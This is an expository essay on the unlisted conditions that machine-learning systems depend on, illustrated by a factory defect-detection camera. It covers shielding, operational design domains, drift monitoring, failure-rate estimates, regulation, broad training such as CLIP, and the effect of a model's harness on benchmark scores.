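A causal diagram reduces everything that might matter to a few variables and arrows, but learning one from data may still leave the list of conditions incomplete. Kungurtsev, Christov Moore and colleagues (2026) write in *"Cause" is Mechanistic Narrative within Scientific Domains* that methods for learning these diagrams assume causal sufficiency, which means that the data include every common cause of the measured variables. They argue that this rarely holds in open systems, where outside influences constantly enter. In medicine, for instance, genes, surroundings and personal history affect many variables at once, and researchers can't measure them all. Kungurtsev and colleagues also report that they couldn't identify a single study of real data whose diagram had passed all its statistical tests of independence.

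They make an exception for physics and engineering, where they think mathematical models can describe causes completely. That exception might cover the optics of the factory camera, but it would not cover the washing crew's choice of detergent or the customer's tolerance for scratches.

Some causal methods don't need the assumption in full. An engineer who suspects an unmeasured common cause can draw it into one of Pearl's diagrams and see which conclusions still follow. Peters and colleagues mostly assume that no hidden variable influences Y, but they show that their approach can sometimes work with hidden variables. An engineer who leaves an unmeasured cause out of the diagram is still assuming that it doesn't exist or doesn't matter, which makes the diagram a frame in Fauriat's sense.

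Loftus (2024), in *Position*, answers objections of this general kind by asking whether they apply equally to models that only predict, and this one mostly does. If the engineers have never thought about the detergent, changing it can ruin both a predictive model's test score and a prediction based on a diagram. The predictive model doesn't display the assumption. Loftus accepts that causal models assume more, but considers this an advantage when the extra assumptions are testable. If a diagram has an arrow from X to Y, and an experimenter changes X without any effect on Y, the diagram is wrong. The same experiment wouldn't refute a predictive model, and people might go on acting as if X were a cause.

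He also asks critics to judge a model by its purpose. Classical mechanics is false at speeds near that of light, but it works well for steering a car. An engineer may know of a hundred influences on the camera and still draw only five in her diagram, if the other ninety-five are too weak to change the camera's decisions. That defence covers causes that somebody has considered and found negligible, and the detergent was not one of them. The engineer can test any arrow she has drawn by experiment, but she won't design an experiment on the detergent until it occurs to her that it might matter.

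## The view that a complete list is not needed

An engineer can protect the factory camera from some changes without first thinking of them. If she encloses the camera, its lamp and a short stretch of belt in a steel box, no outside light can reach the parts, whether it is sunlight from the loading door, a welder's flash or something nobody has listed. The box is an example of shielding, which means using physical or organisational measures to keep disturbing factors away, including unnamed ones. The view that nobody needs a complete list relies on shielding, along with ways to notice what gets past it and limit the harm.

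### Regularities that come from machines

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright gives shielding a central place in *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, a chapter of her book *The Dappled World* (1999). She argues that regular behaviour comes from what she calls a nomological machine, an arrangement of parts that is stable enough, in a stable enough environment, to behave the same way each time it runs. The sun and its planets form a natural one, but people have to build most of them. In her view, a law of nature, in the sense of a regularity, holds only while its machine runs properly.

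A system's behavior depends on how its parts are arranged as well as on which parts it has. Cartwright notes that resistors and capacitors thrown together in a paper bag won't conduct a current. She also describes a device containing two electrons. A magnetic field steers one of them into a side chamber, where it ends up closer to the other than it started, even though the two repel each other as always.

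The machine also needs a shield. Astronomers discovered Neptune because Uranus was straying from its predicted path. The physicist Richard Feynman saw the discovery as a success for Newton's law, while Cartwright thinks the astronomers had misdescribed the machine by assuming that no further planet was pulling on Uranus. Either way, they had long predicted the paths of the nearer planets well, though they could not have listed Neptune as a possible disturbance. Distance served as the shield, because Neptune was too far from those planets to disturb them much.

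In *Introduction*, a summary of her book's argument, Cartwright says that imperfect shielding produces unreliable regularities. Experimenters, she says, model the influences they can and work hard to exclude the rest, as do microchip makers. She thinks the success of this practice supports a law only if the law includes the proviso that nothing happens that the theory can't represent. Earman and colleagues, who think the laws of physics need no such proviso, would disagree. But Cartwright accepts that the practice is consistent with either view, so engineers can follow it without settling the dispute.

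On her account, the camera's 2% error rate describes the whole machine, an arrangement of box, lamp, belt, washer, inspectors and model. A company that copies the software to another plant moves only one part of that machine.

### Boxes, rinses and contracts

Chapman (2024), in *Meta-rational practices*, makes a similar point about technical methods in general. He writes that they work far more often because someone has changed the world to fit the method than because the method fits the world, as people like to think. For example, a laboratory can standardise its inputs by buying a chemical that is 99.99% pure instead of 99.44%. This reduces the impurities by a factor of 56 without anyone having to know what they are.

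Better shielding is another way. Chapman's examples include vacuum seals and fences that stop tumbleweed from bumping into the walls of a gravitational wave detector. Social rules that keep outsiders from interfering also count, as does security software that keeps hackers out of a database.

In the factory, the steel box blocks stray light and makes it harder for the cleaner to knock the bracket. It doesn't keep out anything carried in on the part itself, such as the detergent film. A rinse in clean water just before the camera might remove that film, along with residues nobody has thought of. A contract can require the supplier to keep the same coating, and the engineers can block automatic software updates. None of these measures affects the customer's tolerance for scratches.

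Each measure blocks a route by which disturbances reach the camera. An opaque wall stops outside light from any source, and a rinse removes whatever dissolves in water. The engineers still have to know the main routes, but these are far fewer than the possible disturbances. The earlier sentence about light that reaches the sensor excluded outside light sources in words, and the wall makes that part of the sentence true.

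Shielding can also work when the engineers don't know which features the model uses, as long as they took the training pictures inside the same box. If they photographed all the good and defective parts under the same steady lamp, the model couldn't have learned to use flicker as a shortcut. Installing the box after training would be a mistake, because the box changes the pictures.

A box also creates new conditions. It may trap heat and age the lamp faster, and it hides a dirty lens from people walking past. Standardisation can do much more harm than that. Chapman credits it with much of the success of modern agriculture, which saved perhaps a billion people from starvation, but he also cites planners who ignored local circumstances and caused famines.

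### Writing down where the model may run

After shielding the camera, the engineers write an operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which they intend the system to operate. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train manufacturer Alstom (2026), describes one for a camera that looks for faulty welds. Experts specified a range for image brightness and allowed the piece to be rotated up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifted up to 5 millimetres.

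The idea of an operational design domain, the set of conditions under which a system is designed to work, comes from automated driving. The international standard ISO 34503, published in 2023, groups these conditions into scenery (such as types of road and junction), environmental conditions (such as rain and light), and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) proposes writing these descriptions in a formal language.

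*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) states that it is impossible to enumerate every driving situation, and says that tests should cover the essential scenarios in the original design. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) describe design domains as necessarily approximate. They say that the range of a single quantity is often easy to state, but that it can be almost impossible to state beforehand how the quantities depend on one another. In the factory, for instance, the highest safe belt speed depends on the lamp, because a dim lamp requires a longer exposure, which blurs a fast-moving part.

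The document also needs a rule for whatever it doesn't mention. Allowing everything unmentioned would let in the new detergent, while forbidding it all would mean the camera could never run, because no document lists irrelevant details such as the canteen menu. The engineers might instead forbid any unapproved change to what touches the parts, what the light passes through, the software or the standard for defects, and allow all other changes. This rule covers the detergent without naming it, but it relies on knowledge of what causes disturbances, and it would miss one that came from outside these four categories.

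*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out a difficulty for the whole method, which is that engineers usually use a learned model precisely because they can't fully specify the domain in which it has to work. If they could, they might not need a model that learns from examples. This objection is serious for driving on open roads but weaker for the factory camera. The conditions for using a model may be easier to specify than the task it performs. The factory engineers can't write a rule that picks out every scratch among thousands of brightness values, but they can say that the box must be closed.

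*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) also notes that limits written for the whole system don't always match the limits that matter to the model. Suppose the document permits any brightness from 80 to 120 and any rotation up to 30 degrees. The training pictures may include dim parts and rotated parts but no part that was both. A dim, rotated part is then inside the design domain but unlike anything the model was trained on. The paper calls such an input in-domain but not in-distribution, and it makes the surrounding system responsible for giving the model only inputs that are both.

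*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending design domains to all AI systems, including general models that handle both text and images. Most assessments of algorithms examine general properties without specifying where people will use the system. The paper compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements. It concludes that a general model needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

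### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

A written limit protects the camera only if something enforces it. The simplest check compares each measurement with its permitted range. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, propose a stricter one that also covers combinations. They treat each set of conditions recorded in the past as an anchor point. A new set of conditions gets a score for its closeness to each anchor, from nearly 0 when it is far away to 1 when it is identical. For a single measured quantity x, an anchor xᵢ and a width s, the score is

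αᵢ(x) = exp( −(x − xᵢ)² / 2s² ).

The scores for N anchors combine into one:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

The system accepts x if α(x) is at least a threshold ζ. Suppose the engineers have recorded brightness values of 100 and 110, and set the width at 5 and the threshold at 0.5. A new value of 105 scores about 0.61 for each anchor, and its combined score is about 0.85, so the system accepts it. A value of 125 has a combined score of about 0.01, so the system rejects it. In practice there would be thousands of anchors and several quantities. The method uses held-out ordinary cases to set the threshold, which limits how many acceptable inputs the system rejects. If the engineers also have examples of unacceptable conditions, the method narrows the scores around nearby anchors until those examples fall below the threshold.

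Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial problems and on one real case from aviation. Their design domain can include relations that no expert wrote down, because these are present in the data, but it can't include a quantity that nobody measured. If the factory records only brightness, belt speed and temperature, a change of detergent doesn't affect the score.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe another kind of protection, which works inside the model. A certificate of robustness guarantees that no change smaller than some size c to a given input will alter the model's answer. One way to get this guarantee is to build the network so that its output can't change by more than K times the change in its input. If a picture's score is m above the cut-off for "defective", no change to the picture smaller than m/K can bring the score below the cut-off. The certificate covers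 every change below the certified size, so the engineers don't have to list what might cause one.

"Small" has a technical meaning here, however. A common measure of a change's size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the pixels. In a picture with a million pixels and 256 levels of brightness, a film that brightens every pixel by one level has size 1,000, slightly more than turning 15 pixels from black to white. A person wouldn't notice the film but might take the 15 pixels for a scratch. A certificate large enough to cover the film would therefore also cover some small scratches, and the model's output would have to stay the same when they appear.

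The system needs a way to handle the inputs it rejects. The camera can send them to a tray for an inspector. If the belt carries 10,000 parts a day and the check rejects 1% of ordinary ones, the inspector gets 100 extra parts a day. If a new coating makes one part in ten look unfamiliar, she gets about 1,000, and the supervisor may have to stop the belt. Stopping the belt costs the factory money but harms nobody, whereas stopping on a road can be dangerous, as when driverless taxis stopped in the streets of San Francisco during a blackout.

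### A silent run, and watching for drift

Before the camera controls the air jet, the engineers can run the model silently for two weeks. The model labels every part while inspectors go on sorting by hand, and the engineers then compare the two sets of decisions. A silent run exposes the model to the plant's actual conditions, including any that nobody has listed, such as vibration from a press next door. Hospitals have good reason to do this with medical models, since some that performed well elsewhere have failed on local patients.

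It doesn't expose the model to conditions that arise later, or to the effects of using the model. When the engineers switch on the jet, it may blow dust onto the lens.

Drift monitoring, the continuing comparison of a deployed model's inputs, outputs or errors with a reference period, is meant for changes that come later. One common measure is the population stability index, which banks use to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people on whose records a scoring model was built. The engineer divides a quantity into bins. If p is the share of cases in a bin during the reference period and q is the share now, the index is

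PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q / p).

Suppose she divides the pictures from the test month into four equal bins by average brightness, so each bin has a share of 0.25. This month the bins' shares, from darkest to brightest, are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40.

| Bin | p | q | (q − p) × ln(q / p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkest | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.137 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.011 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.009 |
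| Brightest | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.071 |

The sum is about 0.23. By a common convention, a value below 0.1 indicates little change and a value above 0.25 indicates a large one, so this shift is just too small to raise an alarm. These thresholds don't account for the number of pictures. If she calculated the index each hour from only 30 pictures, it would average about 0.1 by chance even if nothing had changed.

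The reference period also matters. Suppose the shares move from the old values to the new ones in ten equal monthly steps. If the engineer compares each month with the previous month, the index never exceeds 0.003, and she misses the whole shift. To detect it, she has to keep comparing each month with the test month.

The index can't detect a change that leaves the share in each bin unchanged. A film that dulls the bright parts of a picture and lightens the dark ones may not affect its average brightness. A new cutting tool can leave burrs too small to affect the average. No measure of the pictures can detect a change in the customer's tolerance. A high index value doesn't show that anything is wrong, since the model may work equally well on brighter pictures.

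The engineers can detect changes in the right answers only if someone keeps supplying those answers. Inspectors can check a random sample of parts every day, including parts the model accepted. The engineers can also keep a set of parts whose condition they know and run them past the camera every Monday. If they put these parts in before the washer, the test will include the effect of the new detergent, even if nobody thought of it. The test would miss that effect if the parts went onto the belt just before the camera, because the detergent affects only parts that have been through the washer.

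### Changes and incidents

Change control requires people to report certain changes before making them. Under the rule about routes, the washing crew would have to tell the engineers about any new product that touches the parts. The engineers would then run the known parts through the washer and past the camera before approving the purchase. Neither the crew nor the engineers need to suspect that a film will form.

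The model itself also changes. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues say that detecting drift is feasible, but deciding how to respond is harder. If the engineers retrain the model, they also have to revise the design domain and validate the system again, which is slow and expensive. They may be tempted to put off retraining, or to retrain without revising the design domain. Retraining without the revision is worse in one respect, because the new model may depend on different conditions than the original did.

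When something still goes wrong, the engineers add it to the list. A general entry can prevent more failures than a specific one. For example, "Test the camera after any change that could leave a residue" covers a new cutting oil as well as the detergent that caused the problem, while "Do not use that detergent" only prevents the same mistake.

### Estimating what is still missing

An engineer who has seen no failures can still calculate how high the failure rate might be. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives close to 3/n when n is large, because ln 20 is almost exactly 3. So after 300 trials without a failure, she can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%.

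That is weaker than it sounds. Suppose inspectors check 300 parts that the camera accepted during the silent run and find no defects. Up to about 1% of accepted parts may still be defective. If 2% of all parts are defective, the model could be missing half of them. To show that it misses no more than about a tenth of the defects, the inspectors would need to check 1,500 accepted parts and find no defects.

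For the most dangerous uses, the required number of trials is impractical. European railway standards require functions such as interlocking, which prevents conflicting train movements, to have less than one hazardous failure in 100 million hours. Demonstrating this through failure-free operation alone would take 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years for one system and 34 years for a thousand identical ones. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues note that AI models typically aim for an accuracy of 80% to 99%, and that railways don't currently use AI for safety-critical functions.

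A record of past failures allows another estimate. Alan Turing devised it during his wartime work on codes, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a company has recorded 1,000 incidents with its cameras and sorted them by cause. Forty of the causes have occurred only once. The chance that the next incident has a cause not yet on the list is then about

(causes seen exactly once) / (all incidents) = 40 / 1,000 = 4%.

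The reason is that when we remove any one incident from the record, its cause is missing from the other 999 only if that cause occurred once. This is true of 40 of the 1,000 incidents, so the next incident should have a new cause about 4% of the time.

This partly answers Chapman's objection that nobody can give a sound probability to "something else happens". Good and Turing's method estimates that probability from a list of past incidents, without describing the missing causes, but it gives only their combined share. A single missing cause behind 4% of incidents would almost certainly have turned up already, so the 4% is probably spread over many rare causes, perhaps 40 with a share of one in 1,000 each.

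The result also depends on how the company sorts its incidents. If 30 of the 40 causes seen once were different sources of stray light, an engineer might combine them under "stray light". Only ten causes would then have occurred once, and the estimate would fall to 1%. Each figure is correct for its own list. Under the broader categories, a flash from a new kind of torch would not count as a new cause. The broader category is the useful one if a box can keep out all light, whatever its source.

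Repairs also change what the figure means. If the company has 100 incidents a year and 4% have new causes, about four incidents a year have new causes. If it permanently fixes every known cause, only those four remain. The estimated chance that the next incident has a new cause is then close to 100%, although the cameras are far more reliable than before.

Both estimates assume that cases are independent and that conditions stay stable. If one change of detergent causes 50 incidents in a week, it won't be counted among the causes seen exactly once, and the method may underestimate how often new causes arise. The company should count those 50 incidents as one. Stability is harder to ensure, because a thousand incidents from factories with steel boxes don't show how often new causes will appear in a factory without them, and 3,000 successful trials in summer may not include any winter conditions.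 The engineers no longer need to know what the missing conditions are, but they do need the rate of surprises to stay roughly the same.

### How the rules treat an unfinished list

Several standards and laws allow the list to be incomplete. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though no component has broken, for instance because low sun interferes with a sensor. It divides scenarios into four groups by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Manufacturers reduce known hazards by changing the design or restricting where the vehicle may drive. They look for unknown hazards through varied testing and through monitoring after release, and treat any they find as known hazards. The standard requires them to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, not that no unknown hazards remain. To argue that the risk is acceptable, they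 need estimates like those above, which depend on the same assumptions.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan. Its guidance for AI devices became final in December 2024, and the agency reissued it in August 2025. The plan describes the changes a manufacturer expects to make to a model, explains how it will make and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, it might retrain a model on images from a new scanner and release the new version only if it passes the agreed tests. A significant change that isn't in the plan generally needs a new review. The FDA therefore asks for a complete account of the changes the manufacturer may make, which are under the manufacturer's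 control, but not of everything that may happen in hospitals.

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use that state the accuracy users can expect and "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. The provider must also monitor the system by collecting performance data throughout its life, take account of risks the data reveal, and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The list of circumstances in the instructions is incomplete by design, and monitoring and reporting help the provider extend it.

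These duties do not apply yet. *The National Law Review*, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 have postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues expect many railway applications to count as high-risk. A camera that only sorts scratched parts probably would not. Regulators' adoption of this approach shows that they consider it workable, but it is not evidence of how many failures the approach prevents.

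### Safeguards with conditions of their own

Every safeguard has conditions of its own. The steel box works only if someone closes it. The engineers can install a sensor on the door, but then the sensor has to work, and a second sensor to check the first would have the same weakness. Philosophers have met the same problem when trying to list every exception to a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from Canfield and Lehrer (1961), the law that a thread breaks if it carries more weight than it can bear. The law fails if a magnet holds up the weight, so it needs a clause excluding magnets, and then clauses for everything else that could do the same. Canfield and Lehrer concluded that trying to define the ceteris paribus clause away always leads to an infinite regress.

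Christensen and colleagues faced this regress when choosing how to detect unfamiliar inputs. They decided against a neural network because it would also have to be trained and validated, and so "would itself require another ODD". They chose a fixed formula instead. The formula also has conditions, such as accurate measurements and enough anchor points, but an engineer can inspect each of them.

That choice suggests part of the reply. The regress would be fatal if each safeguard had conditions as numerous and obscure as those of the model it protects. A switch on the door of the box has far fewer. The supervisor can test it every morning by opening the door and seeing whether the belt stops. The engineers can also wire the switch so that the belt runs only while current flows through it. Any fault that interrupts the current, such as a cut wire, a blown fuse or a power failure, then stops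 the belt. This wiring covers unnamed faults in the safeguard, just as the box covers unnamed sources of light. It still fails if something bridges the contacts and keeps the current flowing with the door open.

The other part of the reply is that several imperfect layers can achieve together what none could alone. Suppose each of three layers misses one harmful disturbance in ten. If they miss independently, only one disturbance in 1,000 gets past all three. But suppose one disturbance in 100 gets past every layer for a shared reason, and the remaining misses are independent. If each layer still misses one in ten overall, about one in 93 now gets past all three, nearly eleven times as many as before.

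Independence is therefore a ceteris paribus condition too, and nobody can list every shared reason for failure. Engineers can make shared reasons rarer by choosing layers that work in different ways. Two brightness monitors would both miss a film that leaves the average brightness unchanged. A rinse, a brightness monitor and a weekly run of known parts through the washer share fewer reasons for failure. The detergent could spoil a month's sorting only if its film survived the rinse and left the average brightness unchanged, and the known parts were missing or untouched by the film. The inspectors' daily samples would also have to include none of the parts that the model got wrong.

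All of these layers need people to maintain them. In another chapter at Meaningness, Chapman describes a shepherd who drops a pebble into a bucket for each sheep that leaves the pen and takes one out for each that returns. One can prove that an empty bucket means that every sheep is back. But some pebbles crumble, so the shepherd has to choose ones that won't and decide which fragments to ignore. He could adopt strict criteria, but he would still have to judge whether each pebble met them. Chapman concludes that such systems can never be complete and always need informal upkeep where they connect to the world. In the factory, someone does this upkeep by noticing that the box door no longer closes properly and calling the engineers, even though no procedure mentions the hinge.

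## The view that broader training shortens the list

A steel box keeps the light constant for the factory camera. The engineers could instead vary the light while they take the training pictures, so that the model learns to recognise scratches under many kinds of light. The lamp's exact brightness would then no longer be a ceteris paribus condition. Supporters of broad training argue more generally that the more variety the training data contain, the fewer things have to stay the same after deployment. The data may even include disturbances that nobody has listed, so engineers could shorten the list without writing it out.

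### Varying the light on purpose

Data augmentation means altering training examples in ways that leave the right answer unchanged. A program might brighten or darken each picture, turn it a few degrees or blur it slightly, and keep the inspector's label. A rule that works at only one brightness then makes errors on the training set, so training moves the model away from it.

Domain randomisation varies the scene itself, usually in a simulator. Roboticists training a robot in a simulated room can change the lamps, the floor and the camera angle on every run. They hope the real room will then amount to one more variation for the robot's model. The simulated rooms needn't look realistic.

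Random variation can also remove a shortcut. At plant A, 90% of the pictures with dark bands showed defective parts, because inspectors took most defective parts to a bench with a flickering lamp. If the engineers photograph all 10,000 parts again and toss a coin each time to choose a flickering or a steady lamp, about 5,000 pictures will have bands, and about 495 of those will show defective parts. That is 9.9%, the same share as among the pictures without bands, so the bands no longer help predict whether a part is defective. The band rule is now wrong on half the pictures, while the line rule is still wrong on 1.9%.

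Drawing artificial bands on the old pictures works less well. If a program adds bands to half of the 9,000 pictures that had none, only 45 of the 4,500 left without bands, or 1%, show defective parts, so the absence of bands is still a sign that the part is sound.

Random variation also covers combinations of conditions. Suppose the engineers vary twelve conditions and give each three levels, which makes 531,441 possible combinations. A set of 10,000 pictures can include at most 2% of them. But any pair of levels from two different conditions, such as a dim lamp with a glossy coating, will occur in about 1,100 pictures, so the engineers no longer have to test the 66 pairs of conditions one at a time.

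Broader training loosens a condition more often than it removes one. The lamp must still stay within the range that the engineers used in training. The engineers also have to choose changes that don't affect the right answer, since a picture darkened until the scratch disappears no longer shows a defect, even if it is still labeled defective. And they have to think of what to vary. Random brightness would help with the detergent's film only if the film resembled a change in brightness, and it wouldn't help with the customer's tolerance at all.

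How often a disturbance occurs in the data matters too. Suppose a share w of all cases comes from one condition c, and the model's true error over all cases is ε. Errors under c are only part of the total, so

error under c ≤ ε / w.

If a fifth of the pictures have a dim lamp and the overall error is 2%, the error on dim pictures is at most 10%. That limit holds even if every later picture is dim, as long as they resemble the earlier dim ones. But if only one picture in 1,000 shows a film of detergent, the same calculation gives no useful limit, because the model could get every such picture wrong and add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall error.

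### Photographs from the web

Photographs collected from the web vary in lighting, lens and background in ways that no engineer chose. In 2021 OpenAI trained an image model called CLIP on 400 million images and their accompanying text. Training moved the model's representation of each image closer to that of its own text and further from those of other texts. To classify a new image, a user writes the names of the possible classes, and CLIP picks the name whose representation is closest to the image's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the task.

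In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared CLIP with models trained on ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 object classes. They tested the models on seven other datasets that show many of the same objects in different forms, including sketches, video frames and photographs from odd angles. One typical ImageNet model made five times as many mistakes on these datasets as on ImageNet's own test images. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the other datasets by up to 75%.

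The researchers then fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 percentage points to 85.4%, about as much as the field had gained in three years. Average accuracy on the seven other datasets fell slightly, including drops of 4.7 points on artistic renditions and 3.8 on the oddly photographed objects. Fitting the classifier to one source had made it depend more on that source, though Radford and colleagues said they weren't confident why.

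CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, and any of them might have explained its tolerance. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five candidates: the number of training images, their distribution, the use of text in training, the use of text in testing, and the training objective. More accurate models usually do better on changed pictures anyway, so they measured effective robustness, which allows for this:

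ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on ImageNet and acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed pictures. The function β gives the acc₂ expected of an ordinary ImageNet model with the same acc₁. On a repeat version of ImageNet's test set, most ImageNet models lose about 12 points and CLIP models lose about 6. If both kinds score 75% on ImageNet, CLIP's effective robustness is about 6 points.

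To isolate the effect of text, Fang and colleagues recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one group of models on the captions and another on ordinary class labels, using the same images. The two groups were equally robust on most of the changed datasets, and both were much less robust than CLIP. A second experiment used nearly 15 million photographs from Flickr. One model learned first from the images alone, then from crude labels that a program made by searching the captions for class names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the changed datasets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same collection. The two models had similar effective robustness, which was higher than that of models trained on ImageNet.

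Earlier research had shown that training on a random subset of the same images lowers accuracy but not effective robustness, which ruled out dataset size as the explanation. Fang and colleagues concluded that the more diverse training images were the main cause. Their experiments are good evidence that the source of the images matters, but weaker evidence that diversity is the reason, because ImageNet and the Flickr collection also differ in other ways. Effective robustness is also not the same as accuracy, as the score of 18.8% shows.

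CLIP correctly classified only 88% of the handwritten digits in a classic test, fewer than a far simpler model fitted directly to the pixels. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images like those digits. They called it naive to assume that a large and varied dataset will make every later input familiar. They also warned that a zero-shot model can still use a misleading pattern if the pattern occurs in both the web data and the test. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), a later pilot study, found that CLIP's advantage was mostly limited to naturally occurring changes, and that CLIP generally did no better than standard models on the rest of the benchmark.

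### Changes of wording, tools and format

Large language models were trained on far more varied data than CLIP, but their performance also depends on the wording of the request, a condition that the factory camera doesn't have. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) calls this sensitivity well documented and collects earlier results. In one, Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023, scored 9.38% on a test with the worst of several equivalent prompts and 45.48 points more with the best. Another study of 20 models and 39 tasks found that paraphrasing could change which model did better.

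Some of that sensitivity may come from the way models are tested. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. They traced much of the variation to rigid scoring, which rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. For example, a program that accepts only "B" will mark "the second option" as wrong. They concluded that modern models tolerate rewording better than researchers had believed.

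*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's output score into contributions from combinations of input words, then measures sensitivity as how much small changes to the prompt alter those contributions. Across 50 open models, sensitivity was lower in larger models, in models with additional training on worked examples, and when the prompt included solved examples. These results support the expectation that conditions on wording will loosen as models improve. They don't show that broader data are responsible, since a larger model can learn from the same data as a smaller one.

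Many models now act as agents, carrying out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a database. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) define three measures of an agent's robustness. Each is the agent's accuracy under one kind of disturbance divided by its accuracy without it, capped at 1. The first disturbance is a reworded request, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". The second is a harmless change in the surroundings, such as a new date format or a database that returns its columns in another order. The third is a tool that fails or times out. An agent that completes 80 of 100 tasks normally and 72 after rewording scores 0.9 on the first measure.

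They evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy had risen much faster. This result is only partial evidence against the view, because their overall score also includes consistency between runs and the accuracy of the agent's stated confidence, and they say these two areas, not robustness, most urgently need research. The ratios also miss changes that cancel out. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks and succeed at ten others, its score is still 1.

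### One model, two harnesses

A harness is the software around a model. It determines which tools the model can use, what information carries over between steps, and what happens when the record of past steps grows too long. A score can depend heavily on the harness, as a recent example shows.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, all of which people can solve. On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports results for OpenAI's flagship model with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve hidden reasoning between steps and condense long histories into summaries. Astra's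 best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two harnesses reach their best scores at different levels of effort. The difference between them is 35.9 percentage points at maximum effort and 80.5 at low effort. Changing the effort moves the score by up to 45 points in the standard harness but by only about 3 in the adapter. A list of conditions for Astra's performance would therefore need an entry for reasoning effort with the standard harness but could almost omit it with the adapter.

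OpenAI had investigated the cause in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

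OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but its explanation is plausible. It trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that removes that reasoning is a distribution shift. A simpler explanation is that the models play badly because they forget their plans after each move, and a person who did the same would play badly too. If so, the low score comes from the standard harness removing useful reasoning, not from fragility. ARC Prize responds that the standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and that a truly general system should manage with it.

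People can easily drop such a condition when they repeat a score. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, describes a widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW had printed the comparison itself. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. TNW also reports that Nvidia built a harness that took another company's model, Claude Opus 5, from 30.2% to clearing every level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now labels each result with its harness.

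These scores fit Cartwright's account of regularities, since each applies to a particular arrangement of model and software. Their implications for broad training are less clear. With the adapter, Astra solved nearly all of the games, though it had never seen them before, and usually took fewer moves than the typical person. It handled new situations remarkably well, but the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says that they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

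### A model with no fixed task

The factory camera has one job, so its engineers can write an operational design domain for it. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know in advance what users will ask it to do, and each task has its own conditions. If the model needs only three conditions per task where the camera needs twelve, but people use it for a thousand tasks, there may be three thousand conditions to find.

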